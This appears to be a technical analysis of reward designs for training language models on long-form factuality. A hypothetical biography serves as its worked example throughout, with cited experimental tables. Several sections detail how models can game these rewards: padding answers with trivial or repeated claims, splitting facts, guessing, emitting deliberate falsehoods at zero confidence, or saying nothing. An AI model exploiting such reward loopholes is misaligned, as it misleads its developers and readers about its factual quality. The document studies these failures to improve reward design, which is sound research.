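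Small details of the formula can change the selection. Chen and colleagues divide the number of correct claims by the total plus one, to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. With this formula, the expected score for Marsh is 0.48 with one claim, 0.62 with two, 0.64 with three, 0.59 with four and 0.51 with five, so the best biography now has three claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that this score rises with the number of claims whenever precision stays the same. The effect shrinks quickly, though. At a precision of 0.6, the score is 0.50 for five claims, 0.57 for twenty and 0.59 for fifty.

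Counting correct claims instead of averaging them has the opposite effect and favors a biography with all five.

### A fixed cost per claim

Liu and Wang's reward sums z − ε over the claims, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if p is above ε. At their ε of 0.6, the biography with the highest expected reward keeps the botanist, Scotland and Edinburgh claims, and its expected reward is 0.75.

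This reward applies the confidence threshold of Kalai and colleagues to every claim. In their scheme, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error earns −t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold. Multiplying these scores by 1 − t gives 1 − t, 0 and −t, so any claim the model makes earns z − t. With a threshold of ε = 0.6, one error cancels one and a half correct claims.

The designer has to choose ε carefully. At 0.3 the best biography includes the birth year, and at 0.8 it leaves out Edinburgh. At 1 no claim can earn more than zero, so the model has no reason to write anything. Liu and Wang tried values up to 1 and describe the model at 1 as conservative, with lower recall.

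### Averages of a calibration score

The Brier score alone treats p and 1 − p alike, so the Scotland claim (0.9) and the medal claim (0.1) both earn −0.09. The best average again comes from the botanist claim by itself. If the answer must contain three claims, the best three are the botanist, Scotland and the medal, with an average of −0.076. Replacing the medal with Edinburgh lowers the average to −0.116, because a claim that is 70% likely to be true is harder to predict than one that is 10% likely to be true.

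The log score has the same symmetry. Zhang and colleagues average log scores over the sentences of an answer and add a small bonus for correctness, which breaks the tie in favor of Scotland.

Forecasting sites have had the same problem. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster whose average Brier score is 0.09 should skip every question with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, even if they know the exact probability. A human forecaster has to pick from the questions on the site, but a language model can also make up claims it is certain are false.

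If the reward is the sum of the claims' Brier penalties, no claim can add more than zero, so an empty answer scores at least as well as any other.

### Sums of correctness and calibration

The reward z − (c − z)² is worth p² per claim at honest confidence, so in a sum all five Marsh claims pay. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) contains an identity that explains why. Suppose a program shows a claim only if its confidence c is at least some threshold t, and scores it z − t when it shows it and 0 when it doesn't. Averaging this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

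∫₀ᶜ (z − t) dt = cz − c²/2

Twice this average is 2cz − c², which equals z − (c − z)² because z² = z when z is 0 or 1. The reward is therefore a fixed-threshold rule averaged over every possible threshold and then doubled. The medal claim, at a confidence of 0.1, counts only at thresholds below 0.1, where a one-in-ten chance of being true is enough to make its expected reward positive. If the model reports its true confidence, no claim counts at a threshold where the model expects it to lower the reward.

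A single weak guess earns very little, but a model can make many of them. Suppose a model writing a biography gives 1931 a probability of 0.4 of being the birth year, 1930 and 1932 0.2 each, and 1929 and 1933 0.1 each. Stating only 1931 earns 0.16 on average. Listing all five birth years as separate claims, each with the probability the model assigns it, earns 0.26.

Overconfidence offsets this incentive at first. If the model states a confidence of 1 for everything, each claim earns 2p − 1 on average, so the model loses 0.2 by including the birth year and 0.8 by including the medal. Once its stated confidence matches p, it gains 0.16 and 0.01 instead. A short training run could therefore look safe because the model would start adding extra guesses only after its calibration had improved.

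Forecasting sites that add up scores create a similar incentive. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says that its tournaments rank people by the sum of their scores and count 0 for any question they skip. Sempere and Lawsen show that when a Brier score is relative to other forecasters' scores, someone who knows nothing about a question still does better by copying the crowd's average than by leaving it blank. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that Metaculus's founder, Anthony Aguirre, defended such rules by arguing that the site becomes more useful as people make more predictions. That may be right for a site that can combine many weak predictions into a better one, but someone reading a biography just gets more guesses.

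Subtracting a penalty ε for each claim changes its value to p² − ε, so a claim has positive value only if p is above √ε. Reusing ε = 0.6 from the correctness-only reward therefore gives a cut-off of 0.77 instead of 0.6, and the Edinburgh claim no longer has positive value. A cut-off of 0.6 requires ε = 0.36.

The table gives each claim's average contribution to four sums when the stated confidence is honest. "Joint reward" is a formula Liu and Wang tried, with ε set to 0.6.

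| Claim | p | z − 0.6 | z − (c − z)² | z − (c − z)² − 0.6 | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botanist | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Born in Scotland | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1.21 |
| Studied at Edinburgh | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.49 | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| Born in 1931 | 0.4 | −0.20 | 0.16 | −0.44 | 0.56 |
| Won the medal | 0.1 | −0.50 | 0.01 | −0.59 | 0.41 |
| Deliberate falsehood | 0 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.40 |

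### A constant that pays for falsehoods

Liu and Wang's joint reward is the sum of z + 1 − (z − c)² − ε over all claims. They designed it to train correctness and calibration together, but eventually chose to train the two in separate stages. A calibrated claim adds 1 + p² − ε on average. They give no separate value of ε for the joint runs, but with any value below 1, every calibrated claim raises the expected reward. With ε = 0.6, a claim that is certain to be false and is given a confidence of 0 adds 0.4. Ten such claims add 4, while the botanist, Scotland and Edinburgh claims together add 3.4.

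Summing the reward over claims adds the constant 1 once per claim, so longer answers gain more from it. When training on single answers, the 1 has no effect, because every answer gets it and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Restoring a cut-off of 0.6 in the sum would require a penalty of 1.36 per claim.

Other parts of the training limit the damage. An answer gets −1 in total if it breaks the required format or if its claims score too low on relevance, checkability or consistency with the model's own reasoning. Liu and Wang's appendix indicates that this penalty also applied in the joint runs. It should catch gibberish and digressions. But "Elena Marsh was born in 1850" is relevant and easy to check, so an answer containing it could pass all of these tests if the model also wrote it in its reasoning.

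The model doesn't seem to have found this strategy, which needs confidences near 0, since about 95% of its confidences were above 0.9. But the reward still encouraged guessing. A claim stated with a confidence of 1 adds 2p − 0.6 to the reward on average, where p is its chance of being correct, so including any claim with more than a 30% chance of being correct raises the expected reward. Marsh's birth year is one such claim.

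### Splitting, trivia and repetition

A sum adds a score for each claim, so the reward depends on how the model or the extractor divides a sentence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives an example of bad splitting, in which "James was born in 1998" becomes "James was born" and "1998 exists". With a deduction of 0.6 per claim, Marsh's birth year scores −0.2 on average as one claim. Split this way, it becomes two claims that are certain to be true and together score 0.8, even if the year is wrong.

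Less absurd splits have a similar effect. Liu and Wang's model writes its own list of claims, so it controls the splitting. One of the worked examples they used to generate training data covers the violence before the Haymarket riot of 1886. It lists "two demonstrators were killed" with a confidence of 0.4 and, separately, that police killed several demonstrators, with a confidence of 0.95. The vaguer claim is useful because the final answer can keep it and drop the exact number, but the reward counts one event twice. If both confidences are calibrated and the cost is set to 0.6, the pair has an expected reward of 0.15, even though the exact number alone would lose 0.2.

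An independent extractor takes this control away from the model, but it adds noise. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) applied several splitting methods to the same biographies and got different numbers of claims and different precision scores from identical text. One method produced about four claims per biography that the original sentences didn't support, and another produced 0.2. The paper recommends deleting such claims. A single method can also vary from run to run. Amatya and colleagues ran the checker VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

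Averages are less sensitive to the number of claims, but trivia and repetition can still inflate them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed how easily this happens in *CORE*. They wrote two sets of five short example biographies, one full of obvious statements and the other full of repetition. They used these to generate training data for Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, and GPT-2, a much older and weaker one. They then used FActScore to measure precision with and without their CORE filter.

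| Biographies | FActScore | With CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trained to be obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, trained to repeat | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained to be obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2 scored far higher than Mistral on the ordinary measure of factuality. In another test, good biographies scored higher than their original versions after about half of their supported claims were falsified and enough obvious or repetitive sentences were added.

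CORE keeps a set of claims in which none implies another, so a claim and its paraphrase don't both count. It weights each claim by −log P, where P is the claim's estimated probability given only generic facts such as "this person exists", so more surprising claims count more. Because the weights are logarithms, the weights of two independent facts add up to the weight of the sentence that combines them, and splitting a true sentence gains nothing. With equal weights, CORE would favor the finest possible split. Jiang and colleagues tested CORE only as a measure, and a model trained against it might learn to exploit weaknesses in the program that judges whether one claim implies another.

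It is less clear how much padding existing training rewards cause. Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with Chen and colleagues' reward, using about a tenth of the original training. They found that the reward rose with the number of "filler" claims, which are correct but don't address the question. Such claims appeared in 36% of the model's biographies. But the figure ranged from 36% to 46% across the methods that produced long answers, so training with this reward did not visibly increase filler in this run.

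### Claims that stand or fall together

Claims in a biography often depend on each other. If the model has confused Elena Marsh with another botanist, most of what it says about her will be wrong. When the reward is the sum of the claims' scores, this dependence doesn't change the average reward, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the claims are independent.

Suppose an answer makes twenty claims, each with a 70% chance of being correct, and the reward adds 1 for each correct claim and subtracts 0.6 for every claim made. The expected reward is 2 whether or not the claims are independent. If they are independent, the reward typically varies by about 2 around that average. If they all depend on having identified the right person, the reward is 8 with a probability of 70% and −12 otherwise. A reader would probably prefer a few scattered errors to a 30% chance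 of a biography of the wrong person, but the expected reward is the same for both. The larger variation also makes the training signal noisier.

Metaculus changes the weight of a question when it is highly correlated with others in the same tournament. A training program could similarly group claims that depend on the same identification and limit their combined weight.

### Weighting claims by importance

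Weights can also reflect how much a fact matters. *MAD-Fact* (2025) takes them from a reference set of claims and computes a weighted precision, the total weight of the correct claims divided by the total weight of all claims. This reduces the benefit of trivia but still favors short answers. However important a claim is, it raises the expected score only if p is above the current weighted average, so the highest-scoring biography of Marsh still has one claim. *Beyond Precision* (2026) weights the facts in the reference by relevance and salience and measures how much of that weight the answer covers, so omitting a major fact lowers the score substantially.

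When claim scores are summed, the cut-off for including a claim depends on whether the weight w also applies to the penalty ε. If a claim earns w(z − ε), the cut-off stays at ε and the weight only changes the size of the gain or loss. If it earns wz − ε, the cut-off becomes ε/w. Doubling the weight on birth dates while keeping ε at 0.6 lowers their cut-off to 0.3, so the model puts 1931 back into the biography. Weighting only z therefore encourages the model to guess about the facts that matter most.

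The way a program measures importance can also create new incentives. *Baichuan-M3* groups paraphrases and weights each group by the highest similarity between its representative claim and any sentence in the answer. This is meant to penalize errors in core diagnostic statements more than errors in marginal text. But a trivial claim in its own sentence matches that sentence almost perfectly and gets nearly the full weight, while a doubtful claim inside a long sentence may get less. By the formula alone, a model could increase its reward by stating safe facts in short sentences and putting its guesses in long ones.

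Weights must also not depend on the outcome. Metaculus explains that to keep a score proper, the weights have to be equal or at least decided in advance. Liu and Wang broke this condition in a variant of their joint reward that gave the rarer label more weight in the Brier term, to counter the growing majority of correct claims. If wrong claims count w₀ and correct ones w₁, the best confidence to state is no longer p but

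c = pw₁ / (pw₁ + (1 − p)w₀)

When correct claims outnumber wrong ones four to one, the formula makes w₀ roughly four times w₁. The confidence that maximizes the expected reward for the Edinburgh claim is then 0.37 instead of 0.7. This weighting discourages overconfidence, but a model that fully maximized the reward would be badly underconfident.

### Which claims each rule keeps

The table assumes honest confidence wherever the reward depends on it.

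| Rule | Marsh claims in the best answer | Distortion it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Average of z | Botanist | Very short answers, or padding around an unavoidable guess |
| Correct claims ÷ (all claims + 1) | Botanist, Scotland, Edinburgh | Padding, especially in short answers |
| Sum of z | All five | Any guess that might be right |
| Sum of z − 0.6 | Botanist, Scotland, Edinburgh | Splitting safe facts into many claims |
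| Average of −(c − z)² | Botanist (next best: Scotland or the medal) | Obvious falsehoods marked 0 |
| Sum of −(c − z)² | None | Silence, or falsehoods marked 0 |
| Sum of z − (c − z)² | All five | Long lists of weak guesses |
| Sum of z − (c − z)² − 0.6 | Botanist, Scotland | Leaving out fairly likely facts, splitting safe ones |
| Sum of z − (c − z)² − 0.36 | Botanist, Scotland, Edinburgh | Splitting safe facts into many claims |
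| Sum of z + 1 − (c − z)² − 0.6 | All five | Unlimited claims, including deliberate falsehoods |

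## Weighing precision against the number of correct details

A fixed cost per claim sets the cut-off for including a claim openly. Most rewards that researchers have tried on long answers instead combine precision with some measure of detail, and the cut-off follows from the formula, often without anyone having chosen it. *Only Say What You Know* gives the conversion. If a correct claim gains u₁ and an error loses u₂, including a claim raises the expected score when its probability of being correct is above

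u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

Read backwards, a cut-off of 0.75 means that one error cancels three correct claims.

### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues built a reward with three terms. For an answer with T claims, of which F are correct, it is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

The first term is precision, with the extra 1 in the denominator. The second grows with the number of correct claims, but at a decreasing rate. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. During training, the original model was also the judge, so it generated its own answer and then compared the two. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

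They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,000 questions written by another model. They used the first 3,000 for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated the most precise of ten sampled answers, and the other 4,000 for GRPO. The table averages results over six benchmarks, one of which consists of biographies. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

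| Reward | Precision | Correct claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision + detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision + relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

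Rewarding precision alone did not lead to very short answers, and the number of correct claims went up, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Adding the detail term raised precision and the number of correct claims again, but the win rate dropped to 36.9%. A designer looking only at the factuality scores would probably pick this model. Chen and colleagues found that its answers contained more statements that were general and true but less relevant to the question. For example, a biography of Elena Marsh might include "botany is the study of plants" and "Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland". Both statements are almost certain to be correct, so each raises both the precision term and the detail term.

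Adding the relevance term fixed most of these problems with little loss of precision. Precision was still 23.1 points above the original model's, the answers had 23% more correct claims, and the win rate was 54.4%. Chen and colleagues used this version, which has no detail term, as their main model. Preference training with DPO reached almost the same precision (67.8%) but a win rate of only 37.8%. The heavier detail weight produced 88% more correct claims than the original model, but it also brought back some of the errors and padding.

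One example shows what the better version learned in training. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model named a founder, gave a founding date in 1738 and said the hospital had more than 170,000 emergency visits a year. The better version gave the year as 1736, named no founder, called the emergency department one of the busiest in the city without giving a number, and added the street address.

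If the logarithm is the natural one, doubling the number of correct claims adds about 0.69λ to the reward. This is equivalent to 0.7 points of precision at λ = 0.01 and 7 points at λ = 0.1, while winning the relevance comparison is equivalent to 10 points. The effect at λ = 0.01 is tiny, so it is surprising that adding this term to a precision-only reward raised the number of correct claims from 30.0 to 38.3. The table has one result per setting, so chance differences between training runs may account for part of the increase.

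The relevance term is the same 0.1 for a narrow win as for a clear one, so padding doesn't reduce it until there is enough to make the judge prefer the other answer.

Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce the gains. In their run, precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the number of correct claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. General factual questions showed the same pattern. Their run was much shorter than the original and updated only a small set of added weights, so the result shows the limits of training on that scale but does not refute the method. They also found that leaving irrelevant claims out of the count lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that wrote long answers. Ordinary precision figures therefore overstate how accurate these answers are about their subject.

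### All or nothing for the whole answer

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), a different group from the designers of the three-term reward, attribute the padding to partial credit. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between the whole answer and a set of retrieved web documents, and 0 otherwise.

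If the checker catches every error and the claims are independent, the expected reward is the chance that all of them are correct, which is the product of their probabilities:

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

For Marsh, adding the claims in order gives expected rewards of 0.95, 0.86, 0.60, 0.24 and 0.02. A trivial truth multiplies the expected reward by 1, so there is no incentive to pad. But no other claim raises the expected reward either. An answer with no claims contradicts nothing and gets the full reward of 1, so making no claims has the highest expected reward.

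How much a doubtful claim lowers the product of all the claims' probabilities of being correct depends on the other claims. Adding a claim with an even chance of being correct halves the product. That lowers it by 0.36 in an answer with three other claims at 0.9 each, but by only 0.06 in an answer with twenty such claims, because the longer answer probably contains an error already. If one claim is certainly wrong, the product is already zero and further errors don't lower it.

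Unlike the expected value of a sum, this reward also depends on whether errors in the claims are correlated. For twenty claims that are each 70% likely to be correct, the chance that all are correct is 0.08% if they are independent and 70% if they all depend only on identifying the right person. The reward therefore favors answers whose errors tend to occur together.

Chen, Asai and colleagues use two safeguards against short answers. The first is a penalty for drifting from the original model. It equals a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the two models' answer probabilities differ. In one test with β at 0.001, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers, and raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The main run on the larger of their two models used 0.001, so the failure probably occurred on the smaller one. The second safeguard is to stop training early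 if the score on any test of general ability falls by more than 10%.

In theory, the penalty is too weak to stop the model from learning to make no claims. Suppose the original model would give a particular claim-free reply once in a million times. Always giving that reply would incur a penalty of β × ln(1,000,000), or about 0.04 at the larger coefficient, while the expected reward for a question like the one about Marsh would rise from 0.02 to 1. The penalty seems to work by slowing the drift toward such replies so that training ends before the model always gives them, which makes the stopping rule more important than it looks.

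In experiments, the model trained with Binary RAR reached a good balance between precision and the number of correct details. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B were trained on real user questions to compare Binary RAR with a reward for the share of correct claims, measured by VeriScore. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval is a test in which a judge compares answers to general instructions.

| Qwen3-8B | Wrong claims, long answers | AlpacaEval |
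|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 53.9 |

On biographies, the model cut mostly incorrect claims. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to partial credit because the VeriScore reward, as the paper describes it, had no relevance term. Chen and colleagues had already found that a model rewarded for precision without relevance loses to the original model. A binary reward that gave 1 when VeriScore precision was above 0.5 also lowered general quality. Chen, Asai and colleagues conclude that the checker has to judge the answer as a whole as well as give a binary verdict.

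Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had less success in *From Refuse to Richness*, where they trained Qwen3-4B with their own all-or-nothing reward. The share of answers with no unsupported sentences rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but coverage of the points that a good answer should contain fell from 45.9% to 33.4%. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, coverage fell from 36.4% to 16.3%, and the average number of claims fell from 19.4 to 8.6. In early runs on that model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps.

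### Continuous and binary rewards side by side

*Only Say What You Know* trained five models with both kinds of reward and tested them on five benchmarks. Here the continuous reward did include terms for detail and relevance. The scores are VeriScore F1, which combines precision with recall. Recall is the number of correct claims divided by a target K, capped at 1.

| Model | Original | Continuous reward | Binary RAR | Calibration-Aware Generation |
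|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Scores under the two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, and neither reward changed the original scores of the two smaller Qwen models by as much as one point. Both rewards improved the Llama models' scores, but by raising recall. For Llama-3.1-8B, recall rose from 67.7% to about 81% under either reward, while precision stayed near 63%. The Llama models first had to learn to reason before answering, which may explain part of the gain. Even so, the model said more under the all-or-nothing reward, which should have pushed it to say less.

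In the original paper, Chen, Asai and colleagues found that Binary RAR cut the share of wrong claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 76.2% to 45.8%. *Only Say What You Know* found no such improvement with the same model and reward. Precision on biographies was 30.7% before training and 29.6% after. The two papers used different checking procedures, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the loss of a 30-point gain. The training data or the length of training may matter more than the form of the reward.

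The last column is the paper's own method, which uses supervised training instead of a reward. The model marks each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and then writes its answer from the reliable steps. To make the training examples, a checker labeled a step reliable if the share of its claims supported by a web search reached a threshold τ, and GPT-5 rewrote the original answer to match. On Qwen3-8B, this raised precision from 60.2% to 70.8% and lowered recall from 79.4% to 73.1%. Unlike the two rewards, this method controls the loss of detail step by step, with an explicit threshold.

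### Checklists of facts the answer should contain

A detail term such as log(1 + F) counts every correct claim equally, whether it is Marsh's profession or the capital of Scotland, while a checklist specifies which details to count.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, build the checklist from facts the base model can already state. Before training, they sample eight answers to each question from the base model, extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. The checklist consists of the supported claims, minus duplicates and minor points. They also train a small model to estimate how likely a claim is to be true, using only the claim's text, so reinforcement learning needs no web search. Computing the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore.

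The reward, known as KLCF, is a weighted sum

κ × recall + γ × list precision + μ × truthfulness

plus smaller terms for general quality, length and format. Recall is the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly. List precision is the share it gets right among those it mentions at all. Truthfulness is the small model's average score over every claim in the answer, including those that are not on the list. The three weights add up to 1.

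The next table shows how Qwen2.5-14B's results changed as the weight moved from the checklist to truthfulness. The figures come from LongWiki, a set of questions that call for long answers. Recall is measured against a target of 32 correct claims.

| κ, γ, μ | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.1% | 43.5% | 51.1% |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 67.8% | 42.4% | 50.8% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 69.5% | 49.0% | 54.5% |
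| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 68.1% | 55.2% | 56.8% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 43.4% | 67.9% | 46.4% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 36.9% | 72.4% | 42.2% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone made the model precise and terse, and rewarding the checklist alone did not improve precision. Li and colleagues chose the fourth row, which improves both measures over the original model. They also compared their reward with simpler ones on a version of the model that had already learned to reason. Rewarding FActScore precision raised precision on LongWiki from 53.2% to 64.7% but lowered recall from 50.3% to 47.2%. Adding a reward for the number of claims gave 56.8% precision and 61.6% recall. KLCF did better than that combination, with 59.7% precision and 66.3% recall.

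Using the model's own knowledge to define recall is sensible, because a checklist from an encyclopedia would include Marsh's medals and publications whether or not the model had learned about them, and so would encourage guessing. But the test for "already knows" is loose. A claim qualifies if it appears in any of the eight samples and Wikipedia supports it. If the model names the right medal in one answer out of ten, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight samples contains it. The recall term then encourages the model to state as known something it usually gets wrong. Requiring a fact to appear in most of the samples would fix this, but would also shorten the list.

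Wang and colleagues have strong outside models write the checklist instead, with required and optional points for each question. Rewarding coverage alone raised coverage to 54.6% on Qwen3-4B, but only 9.7% of answers were then free of unsupported sentences. Their preferred reward is 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W, where G is 1 for an answer with no unsupported sentence, C is coverage and W is a relevance comparison like the one above. With this reward, 27.3% of answers were free of unsupported sentences and coverage was 49.9%, both higher than for the original model.

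A single error still greatly reduces the reward under this combination, although they describe it as soft. An answer that covers every point and wins the comparison but contains one unsupported sentence earns 0.5, the same as an answer that covers nothing and loses the comparison but contains no unsupported sentences.

### The harmonic mean of precision and recall

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R). It differs from a plain average mainly when one of the two is very low. An answer with one safe fact might have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.05. Its average is 0.53, slightly higher than the average for an answer with 0.5 on both, but its F1 is only 0.10.

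*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim et al., 2026) uses this mean to correct a reward that measured only recall. Rubric rewards, which are common in medicine and other fields where questions have no single right answer, add up the points on a checklist that an answer covers. When Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with such a reward on about 12,500 medical questions, its answers became almost four times as long, and a GPT-5.4 judge preferred them to the original model's in only 3.1% of cases.

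Their replacement, FORK, is a weighted harmonic mean

(1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

where β above 1 favors recall. (This β has nothing to do with the coefficient of the KL penalty.) P is the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. To decide what is necessary, a grading model splits one unit of credit for each checklist point among the sentences that address it, then sets a threshold for the total credit a sentence needs. Five sentences about Marsh's birth would each get a fifth of the credit for that point, so repetition counts against the answer.

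| Reward | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.6% | 46.6% |
| Checklist coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% |
| Plain average of P and R | 26.2% | 55.3% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% |
| FORK, β = 1.25 | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| FORK, β = 2 | 35.5% | 43.6% |

With β = 1, the win rate on the medical questions was 68.0%. With β = 1.25, recall matched that of the coverage reward, and precision was almost twice as high. Raising β to 2 lowered precision without increasing recall.

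Counting unnecessary sentences against precision deals with padding more directly than a relevance judge does, but it also penalizes a true, unneeded sentence as much as a false one. In a medical answer, an unnecessary remark about drinking water would lower precision as much as a wrong dose.

F1 also tolerates more guessing than one might expect. Suppose recall is the number of correct claims S divided by a target of K facts, as in VeriScore, and the answer has T claims. Then P = S/T and R = S/K, and until S reaches K the formula simplifies to

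F1 = 2S / (T + K)

Adding a claim raises T by 1 and S by p on average, so expected F1 increases when p is above S/(T + K), which is half the current F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this cut-off can't exceed 0.5. Until the answer reaches its target, adding a claim that is more likely right than wrong therefore raises expected F1, and usually so does adding some claims that are more likely wrong. With a target of five facts, the best biography of Marsh includes her birth year, at p = 0.4, and has an expected F1 of 0.66. None of these formulas contains the stated confidence c, so the model can state the year as flatly as her profession without lowering its score. Once S passes K, recall stops growing and the cut-off jumps to roughly the answer's precision.

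With the general formula the cut-off is the current score divided by 1 + β². A designer who wants it above 0.5 therefore needs a β below 1. (FORK counts sentences for precision and checklist points for recall, so the result applies to it only roughly.)

The same arithmetic helps to explain a finding in *Only Say What You Know*. Its threshold τ for reliable steps gave the best F1 at around 0.4 to 0.5, and the paper suggests that 0.4 is enough in practice without tuning for each task. The method's F1 scores on the benchmarks in that test ranged from about 0.55 to 0.81, and half of that is 0.27 to 0.40. A measure that penalized errors more heavily would probably have favored a higher threshold.

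### Who sets the price of an error

The table compares the rewards on a hypothetical answer with 20 claims, 14 of them correct. Formulas that require a target number of facts use 20. The middle column shows the probability of being correct above which adding a claim raises the expected reward. The last column shows the number of extra correct claims needed to offset one extra error.

| Reward | Cut-off | Correct claims per error |
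|---|---|---|
| Binary RAR | 1 | No number is enough |
| F/(T + 1) | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| F/(T + 1) + 0.01 log(1 + F) | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| F/(T + 1) + 0.1 log(1 + F) | 0.58 | 1.4 |
| Fixed cost of 0.6 per claim | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Harmonic mean, β = 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.3 |
| F1 (β = 1) | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Harmonic mean, β = 2 | 0.14 | 0.2 |

One correct detail offsets almost two errors under F1, but only half an error under plain precision. Most readers would care which of these trade-offs is used, yet both metrics are treated as neutral measures of factuality.

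Most of the cut-offs also depend on the quality of the answer. If only 4 of the 20 claims are correct, as might happen when the question is about an obscure person, the cut-off falls from 0.67 to 0.19 under F/(T + 1), and to 0.10 under F1. Adding a claim can then raise the expected reward even if the claim is probably false, so these rewards encourage guessing most on the topics the model knows least about. With a fixed penalty per claim, the cut-off is 0.6 in both cases.

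In practice, the tradeoff between precision and the number of correct details has depended heavily on the benchmark and the judge model. VeriScore's K is the median number of supported claims in a pool of model answers, so the target depends on how much other models write. Amatya and colleagues found that the choice of K, the source of evidence and the judge each changed the results more than any training method did. Chen and colleagues reject K as semi-arbitrary and use the win rate to check quality.

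A judge's preference, however, is a poor guide to how heavily to penalize errors. In one example from Chen, Asai and colleagues, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. In experiments by Li and colleagues on a set of hard questions called Factory, the checklist-only and truthfulness-only models had the same recall, which means about the same number of correct claims, but their precision was 26.6% and 49.2% respectively. The judge preferred the checklist-only model's answers to the original model's 81.5% of the time, and the truthfulness-only model's answers only 15.3% of the time. Tuning the weights to win that comparison would have favored the checklist-only model, even though it made far more errors without getting more facts right.

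Someone who knows how much an error would harm the reader should set the penalty. A wrong birth year in a casual biography does little harm, and a user may reasonably want the model's best guess. A wrong dose in a medical explanation can outweigh any number of correct background facts. A single λ or β for a whole training set can't suit both cases. A developer can set the cut-off directly for each kind of question by deducting an amount for every claim, perhaps 0.4 for the biography and 0.95 for the dose, and handle relevance in a separate term.

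## Partial credit for claims that are hedged or left out

A penalty per claim lets the model choose only between including a claim and omitting it, but writers have more options. A model that thinks there is a 70% chance that Elena Marsh studied at Edinburgh can state flatly that she did, write that she "probably" did, write that it doesn't know where she studied, or leave out her education.

Most rewards give 0 both for an omission and for "I don't know". But a reader who sees "I don't know where she studied" can look it up, while a reader may not notice the gap if the answer doesn't mention her education. A scoring program can't reward omissions one by one, because there is no limit to the number of facts an answer leaves out. It can count statements of ignorance, but if each one raised the score a little, the model could fill a biography with them, including ones about trivial details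 such as Marsh's shoe size. Credit for "I don't know" is therefore safest when the list of questions is fixed. With a checklist, for example, a designer could give 0 for admitting ignorance of a listed point and deduct a little for omitting it.

### A penalty that sets the cut-off

In Kalai and colleagues' threshold scheme, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for an error, an answer with probability p of being correct earns on average

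p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is above t, so the best policy is to answer above the threshold and abstain below it. The penalty for an error is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9.

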